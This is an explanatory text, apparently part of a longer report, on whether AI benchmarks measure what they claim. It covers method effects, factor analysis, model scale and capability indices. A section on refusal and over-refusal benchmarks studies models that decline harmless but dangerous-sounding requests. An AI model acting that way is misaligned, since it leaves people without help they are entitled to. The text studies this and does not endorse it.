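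Campbell and Fiske want researchers to make these comparisons before testing a wider theory. Suppose a theory predicts that A correlates with B but not with C. If a researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by watching behaviour, the prediction may come true only because A and B share a method. M's developer could make the same mistake by using multiple-choice questions to test reasoning and planning but written answers to test factual knowledge.

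### The invented tests across 40 models

The four invented tests fit this design, with two constructs and two formats. Suppose the evaluator finds these correlations across the 40 models:

| | R1 (puzzles, options) | R2 (planning, written) | K1 (facts, options) | K2 (facts, written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | – | | | |
| R2 | 0.62 | – | | |
| K1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | – | |
| K2 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.66 | – |

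P1 passes. R1 and R2 correlate at 0.62, close to the predicted 0.64 and well above the evaluator's minimum of 0.4. An evaluator who had run only the two reasoning tests might have reported that R1 measures general reasoning.

P2 fails because two of the four correlations between reasoning and knowledge tests are higher than the correlation between the two reasoning tests, R1 and R2. These are the correlations of R1 with K1, a test of facts in the same format, and of R2 with K2. Either one would have been enough to count against the claim.

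The tests narrowly pass the comparison with pairs that share nothing, since 0.62 and 0.66 are above 0.58 and 0.57. But with 40 models, the smallest margin, 0.04, is less than half its standard error. We can't compare patterns here because that requires at least three traits.

Forty models is a small sample for P2 as well. The gap between 0.78 and 0.62 is only about 1.7 standard errors, so the order of those two correlations could be due to chance. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the size of the correlations. If reasoning and knowledge tests correlated at 0.19, as the network predicted, 40 unrelated models would usually give a correlation between −0.13 and 0.47, and all four observed correlations are higher than that.

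Changing the strengths of the links would not make the network fit the correlations either. For any strengths, the network implies that the R1–K1 correlation times the R2–K2 correlation equals the R1–K2 correlation times the R2–K1 correlation. The first product is 0.58 and the second is 0.33, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Some influence missing from the network must connect the tests that share a format.

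A rough estimate of that influence assumes that each score is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all four tests, one specific to the construct, one specific to the format, and a remainder. Pairs of tests that share neither construct nor format correlate at about 0.575 on average, so the common part accounts for about 57.5% of the variation. Sharing a construct raises the average correlation to 0.64, so the construct accounts for another 6.5%. Sharing a format instead raises it to 0.76, so the format accounts for 18.5%. By this estimate, format explains nearly three times as much of the variation as whether a test measures reasoning or knowledge.

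Real tests have produced almost the same result. Campbell and Fiske reprint correlations from tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each with verbal and pictorial items. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, the form of the items for 21.5%, and the difference between mechanical and electrical content for 11.5%. (The same subtraction gives these figures almost exactly, if one divides by the tests' average reliability of 0.77.)

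Campbell and Fiske warn that nobody can interpret the 61% from those data alone. It might represent a real competence, such as general experience of industrial workshops. It might equally come from features all four tests shared, such as multiple-choice questions, or from differences in how hard people tried. The common part in the invented data is just as ambiguous and could reflect a general factor among models.

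### Weaknesses of raw correlations

Random error can distort the comparisons, because an unreliable test correlates less with everything. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the original method for this problem and for its lack of formal statistical tests. It proposes using several indicators of each measure to estimate what the correlations would be without random error, then testing the differences between those correlations.

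P2 would still fail after correcting for measurement error. If R2's reliability is only 0.7 and the other tests' is 0.95, the corrected correlation between R1 and R2 is 0.62 / √(0.95 × 0.7), or about 0.76. That is nearly as high as the corrected correlation of 0.82 between R1 and K1. But the correlation between R2 and K2 also rises, from 0.74 to 0.91, so R2 looks even more like a test of whatever K2 measures.

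A better objection is that R1 and R2 differ in content as well as format. R1 contains puzzles and R2 contains planning problems, so their correlation might be low because they require different kinds of reasoning. The evaluator could test this by giving both the puzzles and the planning problems in both formats. If scores on puzzles with written answers correlated strongly with scores on planning problems with written answers, but much less with scores on the same puzzles in four-option form, format would be the more likely explanation.

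Whether something counts as a trait or a method also depends on the purpose of the test. Campbell and Fiske note that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure. For example, a model might lose points on every multiple-choice test because it writes a paragraph when asked for a single letter. This habit is a nuisance to someone measuring reasoning, but a company that needs answers in a fixed format may care more about the habit than about the reasoning. Marsh and colleagues therefore recommend analysing traits and methods symmetrically.

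For language models, the wording or language of the prompt can serve as the method. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes this kind of matrix and gives the example of a model that handles Bengali idioms well when asked in English but badly when asked in Bengali. It concludes that the apparent capability was an artefact of English. That conclusion is premature, because the model may understand figurative language but read Bengali poorly. Campbell and Fiske list several possible explanations when two methods disagree: neither method works, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing.

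### How Desai and colleagues assembled 56 benchmarks

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues published the largest study of this kind for language models, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities and 39 on safety.

Comparing benchmarks of the same construct requires deciding which ones belong together. Desai and colleagues noted what each benchmark's makers said it measured, then gave benchmarks with similar aims a common label, the "assigned concept". Where possible they used the categories of HELM, a large benchmark study from 2022, and they grouped the rest themselves. For example, they gave the label "safety detection" both to a benchmark described as measuring "safety discrimination capabilities" and to one described as a "content safety" dataset. They ended up with four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge,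 comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts.

Some of the groups are broad. "Reasoning" includes school mathematics, questions from a law school admission test, guessing how an everyday scene continues, and filling in missing data. If benchmarks in this group disagree, some may be bad measures of reasoning, or they may be good measures of different things that people call reasoning. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and urge benchmark makers to say more precisely what they intend to measure.

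They excluded eight benchmarks before the main analysis. Four were saturated, meaning the best model's lead over the median model was less than 5% of the possible range of scores. The other four seemed to measure whether models followed the answer format. On these, three models that HELM had also tested ranked in a different order than they had in HELM's tests. The instructions for one of the four, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions required two, such as "west north" for a route. On those 52 questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

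Three models are very few for checking a ranking, because swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5. But the models' outputs supported excluding the four benchmarks. On one of them, for example, Llama-2-70B produced no answer that the program could score. The main analysis used the remaining 48 benchmarks, 37 of which had the right-or-wrong item scores needed for a second analysis.

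### Two ways to compare benchmarks

For every pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated a Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. They then averaged these correlations separately for pairs assigned to the same concept and pairs assigned to different concepts.

The second analysis used individual answers. It asked whether one latent trait, an unobserved quantity inferred from the answers, could predict how models did on both benchmarks in a pair, or whether each benchmark needed its own. In both versions, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

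P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's latent trait and *b* is the item's difficulty. The shared version gives each model one θ for both benchmarks, and the separate version gives it two. Suppose M's θ is 1 on one benchmark and −1 on the other. On an item of difficulty 0, its chance of success is then 73% on the first and 27% on the second. A single θ of 0 would predict 50% on both and miss the difference.

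Desai and colleagues fitted both versions to 80% of the answers and used each to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For each pair, they calculated ΔAUC, the AUC with separate traits minus the AUC with a shared one. A value near zero means one trait predicts about as well as two.

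### Reasoning against knowledge

If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different capabilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai and colleagues found no such difference. Excluding summarization, which did differ from the other capability concepts, the average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept matched the average between benchmarks of different concepts to two decimal places.

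The individual answers give a similar picture:

| Pair of benchmarks | Average ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |

Separate traits helped slightly more for pairs of reasoning benchmarks than for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were separate concepts, separate traits would have helped most for the mixed pairs. Knowledge benchmarks are very consistent with one another, but reasoning benchmarks resemble each other no more than they resemble knowledge benchmarks.

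This is strong evidence against reading a high score on one of these benchmarks as a sign of reasoning specifically. It is weaker evidence that language models have no distinct reasoning ability. The reasoning label covers very varied tasks. Desai and colleagues also allowed only five tokens (short pieces of text) for a multiple-choice answer, so most models could not write out any working, and a law-school logic question may test little more than a model's first guess. The models also ranged from half a billion parameters to 685 billion, and the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano. Across a range this wide, the large models will usually beat the very small ones at everything.

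Desai and colleagues say they did not control for such a dominant dimension of general ability, which might hide smaller differences between concepts. They did repeat the analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The ninth was in the same direction but no longer statistically clear, probably because of the smaller samples. So the results don't come only from old models, though splitting by date doesn't remove the differences in model size.

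### Weak agreement among safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero, and the average correlation within safety concepts was 0.29 lower than within capability concepts. Using separate traits also raised AUC more within safety concepts (by 0.032 on average) than within capability concepts (by 0.012).

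The benchmarks in the refusal group may rank models differently because they test different things. Some use plain harmful requests, and others use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A model might refuse every plain request and still comply with jailbreaks. Both kinds of benchmark could then be accurate, but it would be a mistake to call both results "safety".

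Tests don't always need to agree. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition and can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. Someone could define general reasoning the same way, as the sum of whatever puzzles and planning problems measure. But M's developer can't adopt this definition now, because P1 predicted that the two would correlate.

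Benchmarks can agree with one another and still be invalid, because they may share the same fault. Psychologists traditionally check a new test against one that researchers have already validated. Almost no AI benchmark has been validated, so Desai and colleagues could only compare benchmarks with one another.

Some safety benchmarks seem to measure capability. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, though the average difference was only 0.04. This difference could arise because some safety benchmarks test knowledge. WMDP, which Desai and colleagues classed under unsafe behaviour, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model with more scientific knowledge will tend to get more of them right, regardless of how it would respond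 to a request for help with a weapon.

### Refusal and over-refusal

The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Refusal benchmarks score a model on declining harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks score it on answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks because a model that declined every request would get a perfect refusal score.

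Scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks correlated at −0.42 on average, so models that were better at declining harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. The average ΔAUC was 0.062 for mixed pairs, 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks. Separate traits were at least as necessary for this combination of concepts as for any other.

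This result is especially convincing because the benchmarks share a method. Several of them supply both kinds of request, and another language model judges all the answers. If this shared method mainly determined the scores, the two sets should have risen together. When Desai and colleagues replaced their default judge on four benchmarks, the correlation moved only from −0.42 to −0.48. This suggests that the negative correlation did not arise because the judge mistook cautious answers for refusals, which would have raised one score and lowered the other.

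The item-level figure needs more caution because the shared version of the statistical model can't represent two benchmarks that rank models in opposite orders. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't report doing so for refusal and over-refusal. Some of the 0.062 may therefore come from the negative relationship between those two. A single tendency towards caution, which raises refusal scores and lowers over-refusal scores, might explain much of both sets of scores.

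### Format against concept

The benchmarks do not form a complete multitrait-multimethod matrix, because nobody designed them to measure every concept by every method. Desai and colleagues looked for method effects in two subsets where concepts and methods overlapped enough to test for them.

In the first, they compared measures of gender bias and racial bias. If these are real constructs, one benchmark's gender score should agree better with another benchmark's gender score than with its own race score. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark for different groups than between scores from different benchmarks for the same group. A model's apparent gender bias depends so much on the choice of benchmark that a single score is poor evidence of gender bias in general.

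In the second, they sorted all the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program matches with a reference answer, and free answers that a language model judges. They then used a regression to estimate how strongly a shared concept and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. Format was about twice as strong a predictor as concept, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138. When they distinguished only between judged answers and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

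The second of these regressions is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models judged all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The benchmarks judged by language models were therefore nearly the same ones as the refusal benchmarks, and a regression can't easily separate the two categories. The same overlap affects the figures of 0.275 and 0.138, though less severely.

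The one exception, a refusal benchmark in multiple-choice form, ranked models more like the other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks. A method effect would produce this pattern, but choosing a safe option from a list may also be a different skill from declining a request. Desai and colleagues' data make large method effects likely, but a reliable estimate of their size would require testing the same content in several formats.

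### The BBQ benchmark

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks had the wrong label. For each one, they calculated its average correlation with benchmarks of a suggested alternative concept and subtracted its average correlation with benchmarks of its current concept, so a positive result favours the alternative. They ignored the signs of the correlations, citing Rönkkö and Cho's *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (2022).

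The main case was BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias. In one item, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "Not answerable", which is correct because the passage doesn't indicate who is strong. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The idea for this test came from an earlier factor analysis of other data, which makes the result more credible. BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure from the study that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new model could score higher on it by reading passages more carefully, while being no less prejudiced than the old one.

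The result suggests that BBQ accuracy isn't enough to support a claim about bias, but it doesn't establish that BBQ measures reasoning specifically. Bias benchmarks agree so little that BBQ might have matched almost any capability more closely than it matched the other bias benchmarks. The study also couldn't distinguish reasoning from knowledge, and BBQ shares its multiple-choice format with several of the reasoning benchmarks.

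Desai and colleagues found a similar result for DecodingTrust-Fair, which tests whether models' guesses about who earns more than $50,000 a year differ by race or gender. It was closer to knowledge benchmarks than to bias benchmarks, by 0.14. But the hypothesis came from the same correlations used to test it, so the test probably overstates the evidence. To check that the method doesn't relabel every benchmark, they also tested OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, against three capability concepts. It fit its existing label better than any of the three, by at least 0.52.

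### How different the correlations must be

Researchers disagree about how weak a correlation must be to count as discriminant evidence. *Discriminant Validity*, a summary of work on the concept, says the confusion arose because the concept was introduced as a set of criteria for reading one kind of matrix, without a definition that researchers could apply elsewhere.

Freiesleben says that reasoning scores should be uncorrelated with theoretically distinct capabilities, such as social intelligence. Campbell and Fiske ask only that tests of different traits correlate less than tests of the same trait. They recommend including some traits that should be independent, because near-zero values make a correlation matrix easier to interpret. But they doubt that researchers can usually hope for more than relative validity, which is the agreement between tests of a trait beyond what a shared method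 explains.

These standards lead to different verdicts when nearly all capability scores correlate. Suppose new versions of the four tests remove the method effect. The two reasoning tests now correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.70 with both knowledge tests, which meets Campbell and Fiske's standard for discriminant evidence. They would fall far short of a standard that requires near-zero correlations with the knowledge tests. Almost any other pair of capability tests would too, so the stricter standard could not help an evaluator choose between good and bad ones.

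But the relative standard can be too generous. By the same rough calculation as before, only about 10% of the variation in the new reasoning scores is specific to reasoning. With enough models, even a gap of 0.02 would be statistically significant. Evaluators who use this standard should therefore report the size of the gap as well as its direction. The existing reasoning and knowledge benchmarks don't meet even the relative standard, since Desai and colleagues found no gap between them.

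Freiesleben's standard makes more sense if it applies only where a theory predicts independence, and CHC theory does not predict that reasoning and knowledge are independent. Even his example of social intelligence is debatable. In the old data, every correlation between social intelligence and mental alertness was at least 0.29. Either the test was poor or the abilities are related, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

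The best solution is to predict a size for each pair, as M's developer did in predicting 0.19 for reasoning and knowledge. The observed values of 0.57 to 0.78 are much higher, so P2 would have failed on size even if the predicted order had been right.

Near-zero correlations occur among language models, mostly between capability and safety benchmarks. M's developer could probably find a test of over-refusal that is nearly unrelated to R1 and present this as discriminant evidence. The evidence would be true but not very useful, because nobody suspected R1 of measuring over-refusal. Campbell and Fiske make the same point about social poise, which is easy to distinguish from an interest in art but should also be distinguished from leadership. For R1, the difficult comparisons are with factual knowledge and skill at multiple-choice tests.

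## Separating a specific capability from general ability and model scale

Factual knowledge is a difficult comparison for R1 because models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks in Epoch's database, with medians of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch's categories therefore make some difference, whereas Desai and colleagues found none between reasoning and knowledge. Even so, benchmarks from different categories rank models in much the same order, so M's 85% on R1 may reflect something that would have raised its score on almost any test.

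### Three explanations for correlated scores

One explanation is that models differ in how much they have of a general capability that helps with every kind of task. R1 would then measure this capability among others, and "strong general reasoning" might be a fair name for it.

Scores on different benchmarks may also rise together because separate capabilities have common causes. Training a larger model on more data usually improves both its reasoning and its factual knowledge, even if neither helps the other. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Greg Burnham describes a version of this explanation in which companies work on each domain separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and all the scores rise together because companies want every release to improve in every domain. He doesn't choose between this explanation and a general factor like human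 IQ. He also suggests that much of the common improvement might come from models' ability to reason coherently for longer.

The correlations could also be an artefact of which models and tests researchers included. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 old models, which average 40% on both R1 and K1, and 20 new ones, which average 80% on both. Within each group, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all 40 models, the difference between the groups adds 20² = 400 to the variance of each test and to their covariance. The differences within the groups add 100 to each variance but nothing to the covariance. The correlation is therefore 400/500, or 0.80, even though R1 doesn't predict K1 among models of the same generation.

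All three explanations may be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about M. M should also do well at planning if a general capability produced its R1 score, but it may not if its developer bought only a large set of logic puzzles.

### Factor analysis and the general factor

Factor analysis is the usual tool for studying such correlations. It represents a model's scores as

x = Lf + e

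Here x is the model's test scores, and f is its levels on a smaller number of unobserved factors. The loadings in L give how strongly each factor affects each test, and e is the part of each score that is specific to that test, including random error. Researchers choose the number of factors, and a program finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. With standardised scores and a single factor, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

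The six correlations among R1, R2, K1 and K2 average 0.66. A single factor with a loading of 0.81 on every test predicts a correlation of 0.81², or about 0.66, between every pair, and accounts for about 66% of the variation in scores. It would count as a general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many benchmarks.

The single factor underpredicts the correlations between tests that share a format. The observed correlation is 0.12 higher than predicted for R1 and K1, and 0.08 higher for R2 and K2. For the pairs that share neither format nor construct, the observed correlations are 0.08 and 0.09 lower than predicted. A single factor therefore does not show the method effect that made P2 fail. The factor's 66% also exceeds the earlier estimate of 57.5% for the part common to all four tests, because the factor absorbs some of the variation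 that belongs to shared constructs and formats.

Many studies instead use principal components, which give larger percentages because they do not set aside the variation specific to each test. The first principal component of the same four tests accounts for about (1 + 3 × 0.66)/4, or 74%, of the variation. When a study uses two or more factors, researchers can also redistribute variation among them without changing the predicted correlations. In a similar way, two different invented networks could predict the same figures for R1, R2, K1 and K2.

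The percentage of variance a factor explains doesn't show what the factor is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Horn and Carroll disagreed about psychological *g*, but factor analysis alone can establish only psychometric *g*.

### Two early studies of language models

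Burnell and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), they analysed 29 models on 34 tasks from HELM. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and the researchers chose three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension accounted for the most shared variance, 33%, and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

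The names Burnell and colleagues gave the factors may not describe them well. Mathematics benchmarks loaded highly on the reasoning factor, but so did BBQ, the bias benchmark. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which they had expected with only 29 language models.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They removed near-duplicates, which reduced the sample from 3,862 language models to 591. They used CHC theory to decide in advance which benchmarks should measure which abilities, but could not get a factor model with those separate abilities to fit. The factor model that did fit had a single factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, and a general factor that affected every benchmark.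 The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

This failure is some evidence against applying the human network to AI models unchanged, though Ilić and Gignac had benchmarks from only one leaderboard to represent each ability. Model size accounted for 25% of the variation in the general factor. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe the models in terms of achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence that the models could solve new problems.

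### Model size and the scores of 4,395 models

Kearns suspected that the dominant factors in both studies were mostly stand-ins for model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The models ranged in size from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The subtasks are all multiple choice and range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm.

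The subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each subtask from the model's number of parameters and correlated the parts of the scores that this didn't predict. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so size accounts for only part of the correlations. Size predicted some subtasks much better than others, explaining 52% of the variation in scores on a task about humorous alterations of names and 12% on one about who is lying.

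When Kearns applied ordinary factor analysis to the scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. He proposed a "structured capabilities model" to replace it, which has two parts:

capabilities = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed scores = L × capabilities + error

In this model, size affects the capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores. Each capability has its own *w*, so size can help some more than others.

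The transformation corrects for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. Apart from constants that differ between subtasks, it converts a score *s* to log((*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*)), where *c* is the score expected from guessing. On R1, M's 85% becomes log(0.60/0.15), or 1.39, and N's 70% becomes 0.41. A score of 95% becomes 2.64. The 10-point gain from 85% to 95% therefore raises the transformed score more than the 15-point gain from 70% to 85%, which is reasonable if the last few puzzles are the hardest.

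Kearns tried the transformation and the size term separately, which makes it possible to see what each one did:

| Scores | Size in the model? | Largest factors, as shares of shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The results don't support Kearns's conclusion that including size shows the dominant factor to be illusory. The transformation had already split the factor before size entered the model, and adding size left the shares almost unchanged. Size also left more than half of the original factor's variation unexplained, so the factor wasn't merely a stand-in for size. Kearns has a better case for including the size term, which improved two standard measures that reward fit and penalise complexity. But the versions without it fitted better on the measures that don't take complexity into account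 in that way.

The three large factors in the structured model have plausible interpretations. One affects counting and simple parsing, another deduction, sarcasm and causal judgement, and the last tasks that require tracking several changes. The factors also rise at successively larger model sizes, as one would expect if they partly separated easy subtasks from hard ones, so they may not be three kinds of ability.

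Kearns also tested whether his capability estimates help predict scores on withheld subtasks. He withheld one subtask at a time, used the lowest 80% of its scores to learn how it related to the capabilities, and predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for an alternative based on principal components, and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone.

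The structured model's advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). It did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and one subtask, working out when someone was free to go somewhere, produced about 70% of the gap in average error. Kearns also calculated the principal components from raw scores and the structured capabilities from transformed ones, so the comparison changed both the method and the scores it used. Still, both methods had clearly lower average errors than size alone, which suggests that scores on other subtasks contain information about a model that its size doesn't.

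### One factor in 2026, and perhaps a weaker one

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed newer data on 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor still accounted for 75% of the variance in scores, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. They infer that many benchmarks measure the same construct, but they did not control for model size or release date, and a shared cause such as size would produce the same loadings. A loading of 0.76 also leaves 42% of a benchmark's variance unexplained by the factor.

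The strength of the general factor probably also depends on the choice of tests. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models and ran them on ten recent models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one of the three tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so this is only a hint that a wider choice of tests would weaken the general factor.

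Krakauer argues that the factor has already weakened over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, the competition mathematics set MATH, and the programming benchmark HumanEval. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in those 19 models' scores.

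He also reports that all the correlations between benchmarks are positive, but the text counts 28 of them for six benchmarks, which form only 15 pairs, as the figure shows. The count of 28 is correct for a different set of eight benchmarks, where the lowest correlation is 0.42. Among the six, HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU correlate at 0.04. The claim that all the correlations are substantial therefore holds only for the set of eight, although they are all positive in both sets.

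To find out how much of the 90% came from general progress, Krakauer removed the straight-line trend in each benchmark's scores over time. The component's share fell to 77%. Newer models doing better on everything therefore explains some of the general factor but not most of it. (This doesn't rule out size, since companies often release large and small models at about the same time.)

The evidence for the "fall" in his title is weaker. On the five benchmarks, the component's share was 92% among seven models from the year to March 2024 and 77% among seven from the following months. Krakauer interprets this drop as real divergence between kinds of model. But correlations from seven models are very imprecise, and the later models scored closer to the ceiling, which can also weaken correlations. The abstract's lower figure of 64% comes from only four models, whose scores on four benchmarks correlated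 at 0.43 on average. A single correlation of 0.43 from four models has a 95% interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that this result is descriptive, and no second factor passed his test against randomly shuffled data in any period where he could apply it.

He also subtracts the general component from the scores, and the remainders have an average correlation of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of hidden specialisation, with knowledge trading off against programming. But the subtraction itself probably produces most of the negative correlation. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative one elsewhere. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not models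 specialise.

The correlations with only the time trend removed are better evidence. GSM8K and HumanEval correlate at 0.90, MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at only 0.47. This suggests that the harder mathematics and science questions have something in common beyond general ability, although 19 models is a small sample for distinctions this fine.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

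The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a general dimension of ability to compare models released years apart. Companies keep retiring benchmarks that have become too easy, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few benchmarks in common. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale and links such models through others tested on both the old and new benchmarks.

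Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of a model on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the scores and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, so a model with a capability of 150 should score about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

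The formula gives each model only one C, so the index can't be used to test whether one dimension is enough. If M reasoned well but knew few facts, and N reasoned poorly but knew many, they could have the same C. Burnham says the index works because benchmarks correlate highly. That is a sensible reason to track overall progress with a single number, but the number would be just as useful for this if the correlations came from companies improving every domain separately.

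The index isn't a measure of reasoning in particular, either. M's R1 score alone could not give M a value, because Epoch includes only models with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after adjustment. Epoch deliberately leaves compute (the amount of computation used in training), release date and developer out of the calculation. This lets researchers study how the index rises with compute without assuming that relationship in the calculation, but it also means that the index does not separate capability from scale.

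The data have weaknesses that the formula can't fix. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, explains that some scores come from outside sources that generally don't use the same setup for different models. Many scores are also missing. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, develop a way to estimate factors and their uncertainty from incomplete data, but their theory assumes that every score has the same chance of being present. Benchmark data don't fit this assumption, because old models lack results on new tests and new models lack results on old ones.

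The LessWrong post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* adds human test-takers and gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty can fit both groups. This doesn't show that comparing models only with each other requires four dimensions, but it makes a score on the one-dimensional index a poor basis for saying that a model reasons like a human.

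### Controlling for compute

An evaluator who suspects that scale explains the agreement between R1 and R2 can calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what a third predicts about each. For tests 1 and 2 and a third quantity *c*, the formula is

r₁₂.c = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²))

Suppose the evaluator knows the training compute of all 40 models, and its logarithm correlates 0.70 with R1 and 0.75 with R2. If compute were the only thing the two tests had in common, they would correlate at 0.70 × 0.75, or about 0.53. The observed correlation is 0.62, so

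r = (0.62 − 0.525) / √(0.51 × 0.4375) ≈ 0.20

For 40 independent models, the 95% interval is about −0.12 to 0.49, so the evaluator can't rule out that R1 and R2 have nothing in common beyond what compute predicts.

Compute may raise benchmark scores by improving models' general reasoning. If it does, controlling for compute also removes most of the differences in reasoning that the evaluator wanted to detect, so finding little correlation between the adjusted scores doesn't show that general reasoning doesn't exist. Similarly, controlling for runners' hours of training would leave little correlation between their 5 and 10 kilometre times, but this wouldn't show that neither race measures fitness.

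The same three correlations fit both accounts. Suppose reasoning produces both scores and compute affects them only through reasoning. Compute then correlates with reasoning at √(0.525/0.62), or 0.92, and reasoning correlates with R1 at about 0.76 and with R2 at about 0.81. These values are all possible. Suppose instead that compute helps models memorise puzzle patterns and, separately, helps them write longer plans. The predicted correlation between R1 and R2 is then 0.53, which is well within sampling error of 0.62. The partial correlation is the same under both accounts, so an evaluator can't use it to choose between them.

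Whether to control for compute therefore depends on the claim. If M's developer says that a new training method made M reason better than other models of its size, the comparison has to control for compute. A buyer who only wants to know whether M reasons well doesn't need that control, because it doesn't matter to them whether the ability came from the training method or from more compute.

Evaluators often lack the figures they need to control for model scale. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their leading models, and Krakauer could find parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models. Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of scale because it leaves out how much data a model was trained on. Controlling for a poor measure leaves some of the effect of scale in the partial correlation, so Kearns's average of 0.48 may be too high.

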